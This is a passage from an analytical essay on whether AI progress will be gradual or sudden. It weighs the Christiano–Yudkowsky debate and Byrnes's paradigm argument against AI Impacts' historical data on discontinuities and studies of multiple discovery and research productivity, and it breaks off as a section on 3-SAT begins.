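A commenter on the 2021 conversations argued that Christiano's predictions depend heavily on where you draw the boundary of "the field", which both sides have so far left undefined. Suppose a small group invents a "Technology X" and builds transformative AI with it. A defender of the continuity argument could then say that AI was crowded but Technology X was not, so the jump is what the argument predicts for small fields. The defender could use the same excuse for any startup that beats a large company, or for the Wright brothers, who had few rivals in heavier-than-air flight but more if you count balloons and airships.

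Another commenter defended Christiano by saying that you have to look at all startups, not only the winners. If startups as a whole returned 100 percent a year while other companies returned 5 percent, that would count against the theory, but a 10 percent return would look like an ordinary reward for risk. The objector replied that this has little to do with the question, since investors may earn an ordinary return on a hundred bets even when one of them produces an enormous surprise.

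Christiano's own answer was better, because he defined the field by its goal instead of its method. He said he would be surprised if a technology few people were working on rapidly overtook the state of the art at a task people care a lot about, even a task as broad as making money. He added that this does happen sometimes, but accounts for a minority of progress.

This removes most of the problem. If five people with an obscure method suddenly outperformed every commercial programming assistant, Christiano couldn't excuse it by saying few people had worked on the method, because a great many had worked on programming assistants. People could still argue about which tasks had mattered enough to people beforehand, as with AlphaGo, but forecasters can settle that in advance by looking at how much money people are spending on each task.

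Christiano expects such surprises to be rare because, in big areas, people usually invest heavily in a new method while it is still worse than the old one. His examples include digital computers, solar power, deep learning and self-driving cars.

The objector largely accepted this pattern, but replied that forecasters who extend the old trend past the arrival of such a method will still be badly wrong. The objector also thought that progress is more abrupt in software than in other industries, because processors and operating systems handle so many details that an idea can quickly become a product.

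Christiano and the objector were fairly close on timing. Christiano thought AI was reasonably likely to look fairly different within 20 years, but rather unlikely to within five. The objector wouldn't have been very surprised by a Technology X within ten.

Part of the disagreement may come from confusing a smooth forecast with smooth progress. Suppose a new method will double performance overnight, and is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 20 years. Expected performance then rises in a straight line, by 5 percent of today's level each year, even though actual performance will be flat except for a single jump.

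### What other technologies can tell us

Christiano answered that if some Technology X could upset AI, similar surprises should be possible in fusion, rockets or semiconductors, and they should show up in the historical record.

Shah defended this kind of reasoning in the discussion among Christiano and colleagues. If only 1 technology in 20 had a large and immediate impact, he argued, we should start with a probability of about 5 percent for AI. We may not know why such impacts are rare, but we can assume the reason still holds. Shah would then adjust that number if he learned something specific. For nuclear weapons, "totally new physics" would have been a good reason to raise it. He saw no equivalent for AI, because he didn't see why a human brain is a different kind of thing from a convolutional network, a standard design for recognizing images.

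Bensinger thought the base rate was nearly irrelevant. Most shops don't sell books, he said, but that doesn't matter when you are already in a bookstore looking for a particular title. Likewise, he argued, general intelligence has already taken over the world once, in the form of humans, so the modest effects of the first telescope and the first steam engine are very weak evidence about the effects of the first machine with general intelligence.

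Shah's method seems right as a starting point, but the answer depends almost entirely on whether you then find the specific reason Shah asked for. Someone who thinks the human brain contains an important trick that AI lacks has such a reason, while someone who thinks AI developers already have the main ingredients does not. Christiano himself gave a 10 to 20 percent probability to the kind of world Yudkowsky expects. Bensinger said he could understand someone who gave it 25 percent, but not someone who cited market efficiency and arrived at 5 percent.

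### Byrnes and the undiscovered paradigm

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, does think the brain contains such a trick. He calls it a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and thinks language models lack it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he answers the objection that somebody would already have found it.

He concedes that, among technologies with extreme profit potential, it is rather rare for a breakthrough that could have happened many years earlier to suddenly bring massive new capabilities, but he offers a few examples. In 2025, baseball players first made headlines with the "torpedo bat," which is thickest where they usually hit the ball. People put wheels on suitcases surprisingly late. He also lists the original Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

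The bat and the suitcase are good examples of simple ideas that people overlooked, but hardly anyone was earning a living by looking for them. They support the argument about investment density more than they contradict Christiano, whose claim is about crowded fields. Byrnes's better example is belief propagation, a method for updating many linked probabilities at once, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1982. Byrnes asks why nobody published it in 1962. One reader replied that it would have had few uses before computers were common, but Byrnes thinks a 1960s mainframe could have run it and people would have found it useful.

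Byrnes's most famous example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that mathematicians use to study prime numbers. A proof carried a $1 million prize, but as of 2025 no one had found one. Byrnes said that even billions of dollars might not have been enough to produce a proof. He added that the proof wouldn't necessarily be complicated, since many proofs look elegant once found.

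That example is now out of date. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's language model, had proved it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check, and that independent mathematicians verified it with several checkers. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge also tried to produce a version that people could read, but the result ran to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop."

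The only known proof is therefore neither short nor elegant, although a much shorter one may exist. The result also makes it harder to accept Byrnes's claim that language models will be helpful research tools in the same way that Google is, because a model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis seems rather more capable than a search engine. Byrnes was replying to people who expect language models to discover the next paradigm themselves, which would make it part of a gradual process in which AI speeds up AI research.

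Byrnes puts most weight on a different argument. He thinks the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is a fairly uniform learning algorithm that nobody understands. Its design must be simple enough to fit in the genome, yet it enabled people to invent farming, science and rockets. He concludes that an important insight about learning must still be undiscovered. He adds that people have spent decades and billions of dollars looking for it. This helps explain why the insight could remain undiscovered, but it also suggests that it is hard to find and may be more complicated than he thinks.

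One commenter doubted that anything is left to find. He cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who has written that machine learning models have already "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex." He also noted that several quite different network designs perform about as well as the transformer, and concluded that most gains come from scale.

### How sudden would it be?

A secret insight would lead to a sudden breakthrough only if developers could make it work well quickly, and Byrnes expects that they could. He guesses that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research, compared with millions in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models. He expects this to take at most two calendar years. He also expects training to take about a thousandth of the computing power that developers used for language models in 2022,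 which would let tens of thousands of groups around the world train such a system.

His reason is that imitating human text made language models useful long before they could do most human work. A brain-like AI would have to work everything out for itself, so it would look unimpressive for a long time. Because language models are already so capable, investors and customers would ignore the new paradigm until it could do something that language models can't, which is the same kind of threshold Yudkowsky describes. By then, Byrnes thinks, it would be almost finished.

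A commenter named Ryan, who gave the most detailed reply, expects people to build weaker versions of the new paradigm first and combine them with language models, so that the new methods gradually join the old trend. Developers could also add imitation to a brain-like design, even though brains use little of it, because it would bring earlier returns. A simple core doesn't guarantee quick progress. You could explain the core of modern language models in a 30-page guide, he wrote, but it took many years of research to get them where they are now.

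Ryan also estimated how much more computing power AI might need to go far past human ability. In Go, ten times as much computing power raised the skill of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, by perhaps two to four standard deviations on the scale of human players. Going from a skilled player to one far beyond the world champion covers about 5.5 standard deviations, which he estimates takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power. For AI that matches top human experts, he expects only 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, an equal gain would take nearly 40,000 times as much.

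If the new paradigm first worked on a single graphics chip, a company with a large data center could supply the extra computing power almost at once. Ryan expects it to first work on an enormous cluster, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. In that case, its developers would have to wait for better algorithms or more chips.

Byrnes answered that imitation would probably hold a brain-like AI back, just as a person who automatically repeated whatever she heard would understand less. A hybrid system that was no better than existing language models wouldn't count against his view, because he only claims that progress will be fast after the new paradigm overtakes those models. He compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo. Ryan pointed out that this comparison supports a slower scenario, in which language models automate a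 large share of human work, and then a new paradigm, using vast computing power, overtakes the best humans over a year or two.

Another commenter argued that since natural selection works by small steps, every part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it first appeared. If there are 20 such parts, researchers might discover a few, build a mediocre AI, and then need years to find the rest. Someone else replied that researchers won't necessarily find the parts in the order they evolved. Engineers improved the steam engine step by step, but if you copy a modern one piece by piece, it may not run until you add the last piece. That seems right, so engineers may not progress gradually even if evolution did.

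People also disagreed about how soon anyone will find the new paradigm. Byrnes guessed 5 to 25 years. One reader saw no reason to expect it within 10 years, since neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm. Another replied that experiments on the scale of a human brain have only recently become affordable. He roughly estimated that a human lifetime's worth of computation cost $200,000 in 2025 and would cost $30,000 in 2030. Cheaper experiments let more groups try unusual ideas, and newly funded laboratories are seeking other paradigms, so research outside language models may become more crowded.

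By early 2026, Byrnes admitted that language models could do more than he would have guessed. He had stopped saying that they would plateau, because they could keep improving at some things just as chess programs do. But he still expected a different paradigm to bring superintelligence into a world much like today's, with catastrophe or utopia coming before widespread job losses. He argued that language models can't spend years building new concepts on other new concepts, because what they learn on the job doesn't change the model itself.

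A reader suggested a way around this, in which a million copies of a model each collect a week of experience and developers use the results to train its successor a month later. Byrnes thinks the models would also learn their own mistakes and gradually get worse. Another reader replied that this needn't happen if the models learned only from finished work that people or experiments had checked. If that is correct, developers could remove the weakness Byrnes describes over successive models, without a new paradigm.

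## What the history of other technologies shows

If researchers in crowded fields often miss deep insights, the history of ships, guns, bridges and other things that people have competed to improve should contain examples. In *The Biggest Technological Leaps* (January 2015), Katja Grace announced that the research group AI Impacts was looking for them. She started with explosives. Explosive power per unit weight slightly more than tripled between the year 800 and the 1930s. A decade later, it was about nine thousand times its level in 800.

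### Measuring a jump in years

For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), AI Impacts searched for inventions that might have caused a leap in progress, and offered the public a bounty for suggestions. For each invention, the researchers chose something to measure, such as the pounds of cotton a person could clean in a day, and collected historical data. They fitted a straight line or an exponential curve to the earlier progress, then calculated how many years ahead of that trend each new record came. They called a jump moderate if it equaled 10 to 100 years of earlier progress, and large if it equaled more. They called a jump robust if it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

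Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough, show how the conversion works. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the record temperature had been rising by about 0.41 kelvin a year. (A kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius.) A material discovered in 1986 superconducted at about 30 kelvin, and one discovered in 1987 did so at a little over 90. At the old rate, that 60-kelvin rise would have taken about 146 years (60/0.41) instead of one, so the new material was about 145 years early. AI Impacts' own estimate is 140 years.

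The number of years of earlier progress that a jump equals depends heavily on which curve you extend. The power of explosives per unit of weight doubled about twice in the thousand years before 1945, then about 11 times at once with the first nuclear weapons. At 500 years per doubling, that jump equals roughly 5,600 years of progress, and the group's later estimate is about 7,000. Extending a straight line instead gives about 3 million years. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a steeper curve that fits the earlier data better. These figures are therefore useful mainly for telling a huge jump from a small one.

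### Ten large jumps

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported results for 37 trends, or 38 by the final count. Ten events clearly broke a trend, each bringing more than 100 years of progress at the previous rate all at once. Five more clearly brought between 10 and 100 years of progress. Another 48 events came at least ten years early, but the data were too noisy or sparse to be confident that they broke a trend. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, contained at least one large, robust jump.

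The share of all technologies that jump is probably lower than a third, because the researchers chose trends that they suspected of jumping. AI Impacts therefore treats its result as a loose upper bound. The true share may be closer to a third than that suggests, though. The team studied some trends over short periods and could have missed earlier jumps. Grace also says that many suggested discontinuities turned out to be smooth, while others turned up where nobody was particularly looking. If the team was bad at guessing which trends would jump, its sample may not be so different from a random one.

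A commenter on the *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* reviewed the histories of a more random sample of 50 technologies, from aluminium to wind power, and judged that 12 of them (24 percent) had or might have had a big discontinuity. These were quick judgments, and other readers disputed several. For example, the commenter included the type of transistor that modern chips use, but it was at first slower and less reliable than its rival, and the amount of computing people could buy for a dollar didn't rise unusually fast when it appeared. Shah still thought 24 percent was a reasonable estimate of the chance of a jump at some point in a field's history. Another reader pointed out that a jump at one particular point, such as when AI becomes general, should be much less likely.

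The table lists AI Impacts' ten large jumps. Grace left open whether jumps are rarer when people try harder to improve a measure, so the fourth column contains rough judgments based on the case histories.

| Event | Measure | Years of progress | Were many people trying to improve it? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Probably not | One large project |
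| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | Not to this extent | One large project |
| First Atlantic cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Yes, but few with cables | One large project |
| Second Atlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Yes, but few with cables | One large project |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | No | One large project |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Yes | Aircraft reached the necessary range |
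| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | Yes | New design theory, valuable site |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight | About 7,000 | Yes, but few with nuclear energy | New phenomenon, one huge project |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing | About 500 | Yes | Missiles reached the necessary range |
| High-temperature superconductor, 1987 | Temperature | 140 | Yes | New class of materials |

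Half of the ten came from a single large project using fairly familiar technology. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it was a good idea. It lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for four decades. Germany built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away. Its shells rose 25 miles into the air, though Germany had no interest in altitude. Both cases fit Christiano's view easily, because he expects big jumps when somebody makes a large effort on a measure others have neglected.

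The flight and the missile are more interesting, because many people cared about crossing the Atlantic quickly. The Wright brothers' first airplane, in 1903, had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the passenger liners. But its range was far too short, so airplanes got faster for 16 years without affecting the record. The first one to cross without stopping was about four times as fast as the best liner. The missile had to beat the record by a large margin, because an unpowered projectile can't travel that far unless it is already moving at thousands of miles an hour. In both cases, people who followed the new technology could have predicted the jump. A new kind of AI could also improve for years without affecting a benchmark and then suddenly take the lead, but outsiders would have plenty of warning if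 its developers published their progress.

Only the bridge looks much like a case of one clever idea changing a competitive field by itself. A new theory let its designers make it unusually thin and leave out the standard trusses. But Grace isn't sure what caused the jump, and the site, between New York and New Jersey, made a long span exceptionally valuable.

The broader data give some support to the idea that effort makes progress smoother. AI Impacts sorted its trends by how closely each measure matched what people wanted. Sixteen trends tracked product features that were desirable but not the main point, such as the size of ships. They averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, including uncertain ones, and 11 of the trends had at least one large one. Six trends tracked something closer to a product's purpose, such as how much cotton a person could clean, and these averaged only 0.3 discontinuities,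 none of them large.

If those six trends had been as likely as the average trend to contain a large jump, there would have been only about a 5 percent chance that none of them did. That is decent but not overwhelming evidence for Christiano's view. The team had discounted two apparent thousand-year jumps in early cotton machines because the records were poor. Some features, including the height of buildings, also had thousands of years in which a jump could occur.

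### Cables, superconductors and bombs

Before 1858, a message took more than a week to cross the Atlantic by ship. The first telegraph cable carried 98 words in 16 hours. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* reports that, for short messages, this jump equaled 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate. A ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words, and the cable failed within weeks.

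Telegraphs already worked on land, and a fast link between New York and London was obviously valuable. Yet progress on a transatlantic cable depended heavily on Cyrus Field, whom The Durango Herald describes as a paper manufacturer rich enough to retire at 33. The British and American governments backed the 1857 attempt, but after the first cable failed, it took eight years to get another working, which Grace attributes mostly to a lack of support. Field seems to have led all five attempts, spending a good deal of his own money and founding new companies. This supports Yudkowsky's doubts about investors, since they held back despite the cable's clear value.

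The jump disappears if you measure communication more broadly, multiplying the amount of information a link can carry by the distance it covers, as engineers often do. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) used this measure and found no jump of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015. The group later found errors on that page, but thought they probably didn't affect the conclusion.

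High-temperature superconductors are a better example of an idea that an established field missed. Physicists had been finding superconductors that worked at increasingly high temperatures since 1911, and a successful theory from 1957 seemed to rule out any above about 30 kelvin. In 1986, researchers found a surprising one, a ceramic that worked at about that temperature, but it was only 26 years ahead of the trend. A similar ceramic produced the 140-year jump a year later, and by 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin.

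This partly fits Christiano's account, in which a crude version arrives first and draws people in. But 75 years of research had not led physicists to these ceramics, and the crude version appeared only a year before the jump. The discovery also sped up progress, from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace noticed the same pattern elsewhere. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. She called this a quick observation that somebody should check. If it is right, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect faster progress afterwards, instead of a return to the old trend.

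Nuclear weapons are the largest jump since the telegraph, and the hardest one for Christiano to explain. They combined a newly discovered natural phenomenon with a huge budget. Grace estimates that the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars. She adds that by the time people understood that such weapons were possible, they were already worth pursuing on an enormous scale, so there was no long period of small, cheap bombs.

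Yudkowsky uses the nuclear chain reaction as a model of how AI could take off, but AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014) attributes the size of the jump in explosive power mainly to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. The chain reaction helps explain why the energy was released all at once, but not why there was so much of it.

The first atomic bombs were also not clearly cheaper than TNT for the same explosive force. AI Impacts estimates that each additional bomb cost about $335 million in 2014 dollars and exploded with the force of 20,000 tons of TNT, or about $16,800 a ton. TNT cost about $10,400 a ton. Spreading the cost of the whole project over the nine bombs built through mid-1946 raises the bombs' cost to about $111,000 a ton.

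These numbers are very rough. The cost of an atomic bomb comes from what a pilot reportedly told an admiral before takeoff, and the cost of a conventional bomb includes only the TNT. The numbers also leave out the military value of fitting that much destruction into one airplane. Still, they suggest that destruction per dollar, a measure people cared about, may not have jumped in 1945.

### The argument over the Wright Flyer and the bomb

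In a September 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said he expected AI to develop like computers, cars, trains, solar panels or "basically anything else." He accused Yudkowsky of expecting it to develop like nuclear weapons, and asked him to name any other technology with such a discontinuous impact. Yudkowsky answered that he could just as easily point to the Wright Flyer.

He had explained why in his earlier debate with Christiano. He agreed that both inventions had predecessors, but said these did very little. Physicists at the University of Chicago had an atomic pile that almost worked only an hour before they had the first self-sustaining one. The Wright brothers also built prototypes, but none that flew 80 percent slower than their successful airplane. He told Christiano that technology very often advances "in places where investment wasn't dense enough to guarantee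 overlap." On this view, it doesn't matter how much the world was spending on vehicles in 1903 or on weapons in 1942, because so little of it went to airplanes or atomic piles.

The Wright Flyer is good evidence that a small team can be the first to make something work, but much weaker evidence that the first working version will be powerful. The Flyer was no faster than an ocean liner. AI Impacts found only one jump in airspeed records between 1903 and 1976 that equaled more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, a 19-year jump in 1956.

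The atomic bomb was a harder case for Christiano to explain. He told Cotra and Yudkowsky it was no coincidence that the country that built it was practically outspending the rest of the world on weapons and used a large fraction of its resources on the project. He then corrected himself, saying that the United States accounted for only about 35 percent of global munitions spending, and the Manhattan Project for a couple of percent of the total.

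The correction supports Yudkowsky's argument. If 2 percent of an industry's spending can produce the largest jump in its history, heavy investment elsewhere in the industry doesn't prevent surprises. In an AI industry that spends $500 billion a year, the same share would be $10 billion, which a single large company could afford.

Christiano's better reply was that after a few more years and a few tens of billions of dollars more, the bomb would have become a significant but not "totally insane" improvement in destruction or deterrence per dollar. The cost estimates fit this fairly well, since the United States' 2013 plans for new and refurbished weapons work out at about $400 per ton of TNT equivalent. Yudkowsky objected that if you divide by an entire industry's expenses, you can surely draw some graph that makes even the atomic bomb look like business as usual. That is a real danger, although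 people already cared about cost before anyone drew the graph.

Christiano and Yudkowsky could agree on every fact about aviation and still make opposite forecasts, because they disagreed about where AI is in its own history. Cotra explained that for Christiano, AI has already had its equivalent of the Wrights' first flight, with something like AlexNet, and the present resembles the later decades when engineers turned airplanes into an industry. For Yudkowsky, the first flight will be the arrival of AGI, and everything so far is like the history of travel before airplanes.

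### Bridges and algorithms

Bensinger had a more basic objection. He told Christiano and colleagues that whether some undiscovered algorithm can reason as well as a human scientist without much computing power is a fact about the physical world. He couldn't see why a universe that contains such an algorithm should also have more sudden changes in ship sizes or bridge lengths. Yudkowsky strongly agreed. He compared the exercise to using differences in how high various animals fly to calculate, at the dawn of humanity, whether a species would ever leave the atmosphere.

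Bensinger suggested that if the world's principles are easy to discover and exploit, people should make huge breakthroughs in many fields, so a shortage of them elsewhere may be a reason to expect fewer in AI. Ngo agreed, though less strongly than he thought Christiano would, and added that history is also evidence of how competitive innovation is. Shulman argued that contributions average out.

Cotra said the study is about how often someone finds an innovation that greatly improves a technology when people are already investing heavily in improving it. Bridges and AI needn't have much in common except that people are trying hard to improve both.

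This is a good defense of studying history, but AI Impacts carried out a somewhat different study. Sixteen of its 38 trends tracked product features that were not the main point of most people's work, and the researchers didn't systematically compare how much effort went into each trend. The six trends closest to a product's purpose come closer to answering Cotra's question, and they support her view, though six is a small sample.

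Ngo later told Christiano and colleagues that historical cases can also show how rare great leaps of insight are, and how often people exaggerate the difference between old and new technologies. AI Impacts' results support his point about exaggeration. Penicillin caused no jump in any measure of syphilis the team examined, and Eli Whitney's cotton gin was at most 10 to 25 years ahead of its time. Bensinger replied that somebody in 1800 would have learned more about the power of a nuclear bomb from even a little uncertain physics than from any list of disappointing inventions.

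### How far the base rate carries over

Bensinger is right about power, since we can't predict how capable the first general AI will be from the history of bridges. But that history does show how often people suddenly improve something they have worked on for a long time, which is a large part of what he and Christiano disagree about.

The 32 percent is probably not the best number for this purpose, because it covers whole histories, some of them thousands of years long. Grace also calculated that an average trend had about a 0.1 percent chance per year of a large, robust jump, which is about 2 percent over 20 years. But if AI improves as much in 20 years as ships did in several centuries, counting by the year is misleading. On average, about 14 percent of the total progress in a trend came from large, robust jumps. So if you pick a level of performance at random, there is roughly a 14 percent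 chance that the technology passed it during such a jump.

That figure is probably too high for AI, because the researchers chose trends they suspected of jumping, and because measures closer to what people wanted jumped less. A reasonable starting point seems to be a 5 to 10 percent chance of a large jump at any one important level of ability. Shah's 5 percent is at the bottom of that range. It is too high to dismiss a sudden breakthrough, but well short of making one the default expectation.

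Specific knowledge about AI is then a reason to adjust the number. One commenter on the *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* suggested asking whether the theory came before the machine. Thomas Savery built the first commercial steam engine in 1698, 126 years before Sadi Carnot worked out the theory of heat engines, and early engines were extremely inefficient. Manhattan Project physicists could calculate the available energy in advance, and their first device worked. AI developers, like the early engine builders, learn mostly by building things and testing them, which is a reason to expect weak first versions. If somebody discovered a theory of learning like the one Byrnes thinks is missing, the bomb would become a better comparison.

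## What studies of science say about large fields

We can learn from the history of bridges and bombs how often a technology jumped, but much less about how many people were close to the same idea or how much that idea was worth compared with everyone else's. Christiano and Shulman assume that a large field finds its valuable ideas early and in several places at once, and that these ideas are similar enough in value to average out. They cite little data for either assumption, but sociologists have been counting repeated discoveries for more than a century, and economists have measured how much inventions differ in value.

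### Discoveries made twice

Different inventors often come up with the same invention at about the same time, according to Brian Potter, a writer on the history of technology quoted in (Roughly) Daily (2025). Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on February 14, 1876, a few hours before his rival Elisha Gray reached the patent office. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented light bulbs in 1880.

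The sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist, whoever makes it. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, described two such conditions: the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated, and a good number of investigators are paying attention to the problem. This is close to Christiano's argument. In 1961, *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts, Merton had gone further and argued that all discoveries are "in principle multiples" and that those made only once need a special explanation. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other scientists made them again.

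These lists can't show how common parallel discovery is. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, points out that nobody drew them from a full survey of ideas. A list of inventions with two or more inventors leaves out every invention with only one, and nobody can list the ideas that everyone has missed.

The lists do allow a rough guess, though, at how many ideas had one discoverer or none. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 34 had more. Suppose the number of people who find each idea follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events, with an average of λ. Ideas with three discoverers are then λ/3 times as common as ideas with two, so λ = 3 × 51/179, or about 0.85. Ideas with one discoverer are 2/λ times as common as ideas with two, and ideas with none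 are 2/λ² times as common. Alongside the 264 multiples, there would therefore be about 420 ideas that one person found and 490 that nobody did.

On this estimate, fewer than a quarter of the available ideas have two or more discoverers. The historian Derek de Solla Price made a similar argument in the 1960s. The model is crude, and it predicts only about 13 discoveries with four or more discoverers, when there were actually 34. This is probably because some ideas are much easier to find than others. If so, the hard ones are even more likely than the model predicts to have one discoverer or none.

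Parallel discoveries can also come late. The physicist Charles Townes built the maser, the laser's predecessor, from ingredients that had been available for decades. In another passage from (Roughly) Daily, Potter says such long waits seem common, or at least might be. If two people then have the idea in the same month, the first has only a short lead over the second, but the field has still found the idea late.

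The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein have since studied scientific races directly. They used the Protein Data Bank, where biologists deposit the protein structures they have worked out, to identify teams that were working on the same structure. In *Scooped!* (2025), they found that the losing team's paper received about 20 percent fewer citations than the winner's. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), they found that the most promising structures attracted more competition, and that teams finished them faster but did lower-quality work.

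This is good evidence for Christiano's claim that crude versions come early, as long as everybody can see which results are valuable. Structural biologists usually know which proteins are important, and they share methods for studying them. The data provide very little evidence about valuable ideas that nobody has recognized as targets, which are the ones Yudkowsky worries about.

### More papers, fewer new ideas

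A large field might even be worse than a small one at noticing such ideas. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among about 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of the citations. When it published 100,000 a year, the top 1 percent received 16.7 percent, and the bottom half's share fell from about 44 percent to just over 20 percent.

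Chu and Evans also found that the most-cited papers in large fields stay the same for longer, and that new papers are less likely to join them. They argue that researchers can't read so many papers, so they fall back on the ones everybody already knows. The few new papers that do become central tend to get there abruptly, without attention slowly building up first. If the same happens in AI, growth in the field would make most years more predictable but give less warning of the exceptions.

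The main weakness of this evidence is that citations measure attention rather than progress. A field may keep citing the same papers because their methods still work best, not because researchers have missed better ones. Fields also grow over time, which makes the effects of size hard to separate from those of age. A company that hears about a method that doubles its performance also has a stronger reason to try it than a professor has to cite an unfamiliar paper.

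Larger teams also tend to produce less disruptive work. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans gave more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014 a disruption score between −1 and 1. If later papers cite a paper but none of its sources, it scores close to 1, because people are treating it as a new starting point. If they cite it together with its sources, it scores close to −1. As team size rose from one to 50, papers fell by about 70 percentile points in disruptiveness.

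This fits Yudkowsky's doubts about large groups of core researchers, but the score has a known problem. Large teams tend to cite more sources, so a later paper that cites their work is more likely to cite at least one of the same sources, which lowers the score even if the idea is just as original. Large and small teams also choose different projects. A disruptive paper needn't bring a large immediate gain, either. Wu and colleagues found that small teams' work often takes longer to have an effect, while large teams develop ideas that others have already introduced. That is quite close to Christiano's picture of innovations that start small and later become industries.

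There is some evidence that AI research itself has narrowed. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos (2020) used the text of preprints to measure the variety of topics in AI research. They found that variety had recently stopped growing even though the field was growing quickly. Companies' research was less varied than universities' and more influential, and it leaned toward deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power. The study covers only published work and ends before the boom in language models, so it doesn't show how varied the laboratories' private research is today. But it does suggest that a good deal of new money goes to the main line of research, which raises investment density there and does little for the alternatives.

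### How unequal ideas are

Shulman's averaging argument depends on how much of a field's progress comes from its best few ideas. *Technology policy for a world of skew-distributed outcomes* (Frederic Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff, 2000) collected eight data sets on the financial returns from inventions, including patents, from private companies and universities. In each set, the most valuable tenth of the inventions earned between 48 and 93 percent of the total returns.

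In the exponential version of the earlier model, the best tenth of ideas would account for only 33 percent of the total. In the power-law version with an exponent of 1.2, where crowding did little to smooth progress, they would account for 68 percent, near the middle of Scherer and Harhoff's range. Scherer and Harhoff drew a similar conclusion about research funding. Even an agency that backs many projects can't remove most of the luck, because the total depends so heavily on a few big successes.

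That counts against the averaging argument, but money is an imperfect measure of the size of a technical advance. A drug slightly better than its rival can win most of a huge market, and an important improvement to an unpopular product earns little. So returns may be considerably more unequal than technical gains.

Citations are less unequal than profits. Sidney Redner (1998), in *How popular is your paper?*, followed 783,339 papers from 1981 through 1997. About 47 percent had received no citations, while 64 papers had received more than 1,000 each. Among highly cited papers, the chance of exceeding a given number of citations fell roughly with the square of that number, which corresponds to an exponent of 2 in the earlier model. At that exponent, the best of 400 ideas accounts for about 4 percent of the expected total, compared with 34 percent at an exponent of 1.2. Citation counts can overstate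 the importance of famous papers, which attract more citations because they are famous, while a technical improvement that nobody writes about can go unnoticed.

Whether averaging works therefore depends on which of these measures is closer to progress in AI. If citations are closer, progress in a crowded field should be fairly smooth, but if profits are closer, a single idea can easily make up a large part of a year's progress.

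Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, studied how much research it takes to keep progress going. They calculated research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it, which they estimated from research spending and the wages of skilled workers. The density of computer chips doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014, but by the end each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity fell by half about every 13 years.

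These results strongly support the claim that people take the easy gains first. They also show that an industry can improve at a steady rate for decades while its research effort grows enormously. However, Bloom and colleagues chose chips partly because their progress was famously regular. Their measure also depends on which companies' research is counted and on defining constant progress as a constant percentage improvement.

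It also doesn't show whether the additional researchers made progress smoother. Perhaps 18 times as many people found 18 times as many ideas, each worth much less than before, so that progress depended less on luck with any one idea. Or perhaps they found the same number of ideas, and each took 18 times as much work. In the second case, progress would still depend on as few ideas as it did in the 1970s.

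### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

An unusually clear case of an idea that a whole field had missed came from theoretical computer science in October 2026. It concerned 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle with *n* variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true." The task is to decide whether any combination of values satisfies every condition. The obvious method is to try all 2^*n* combinations, which for 100 variables is about 10^30.

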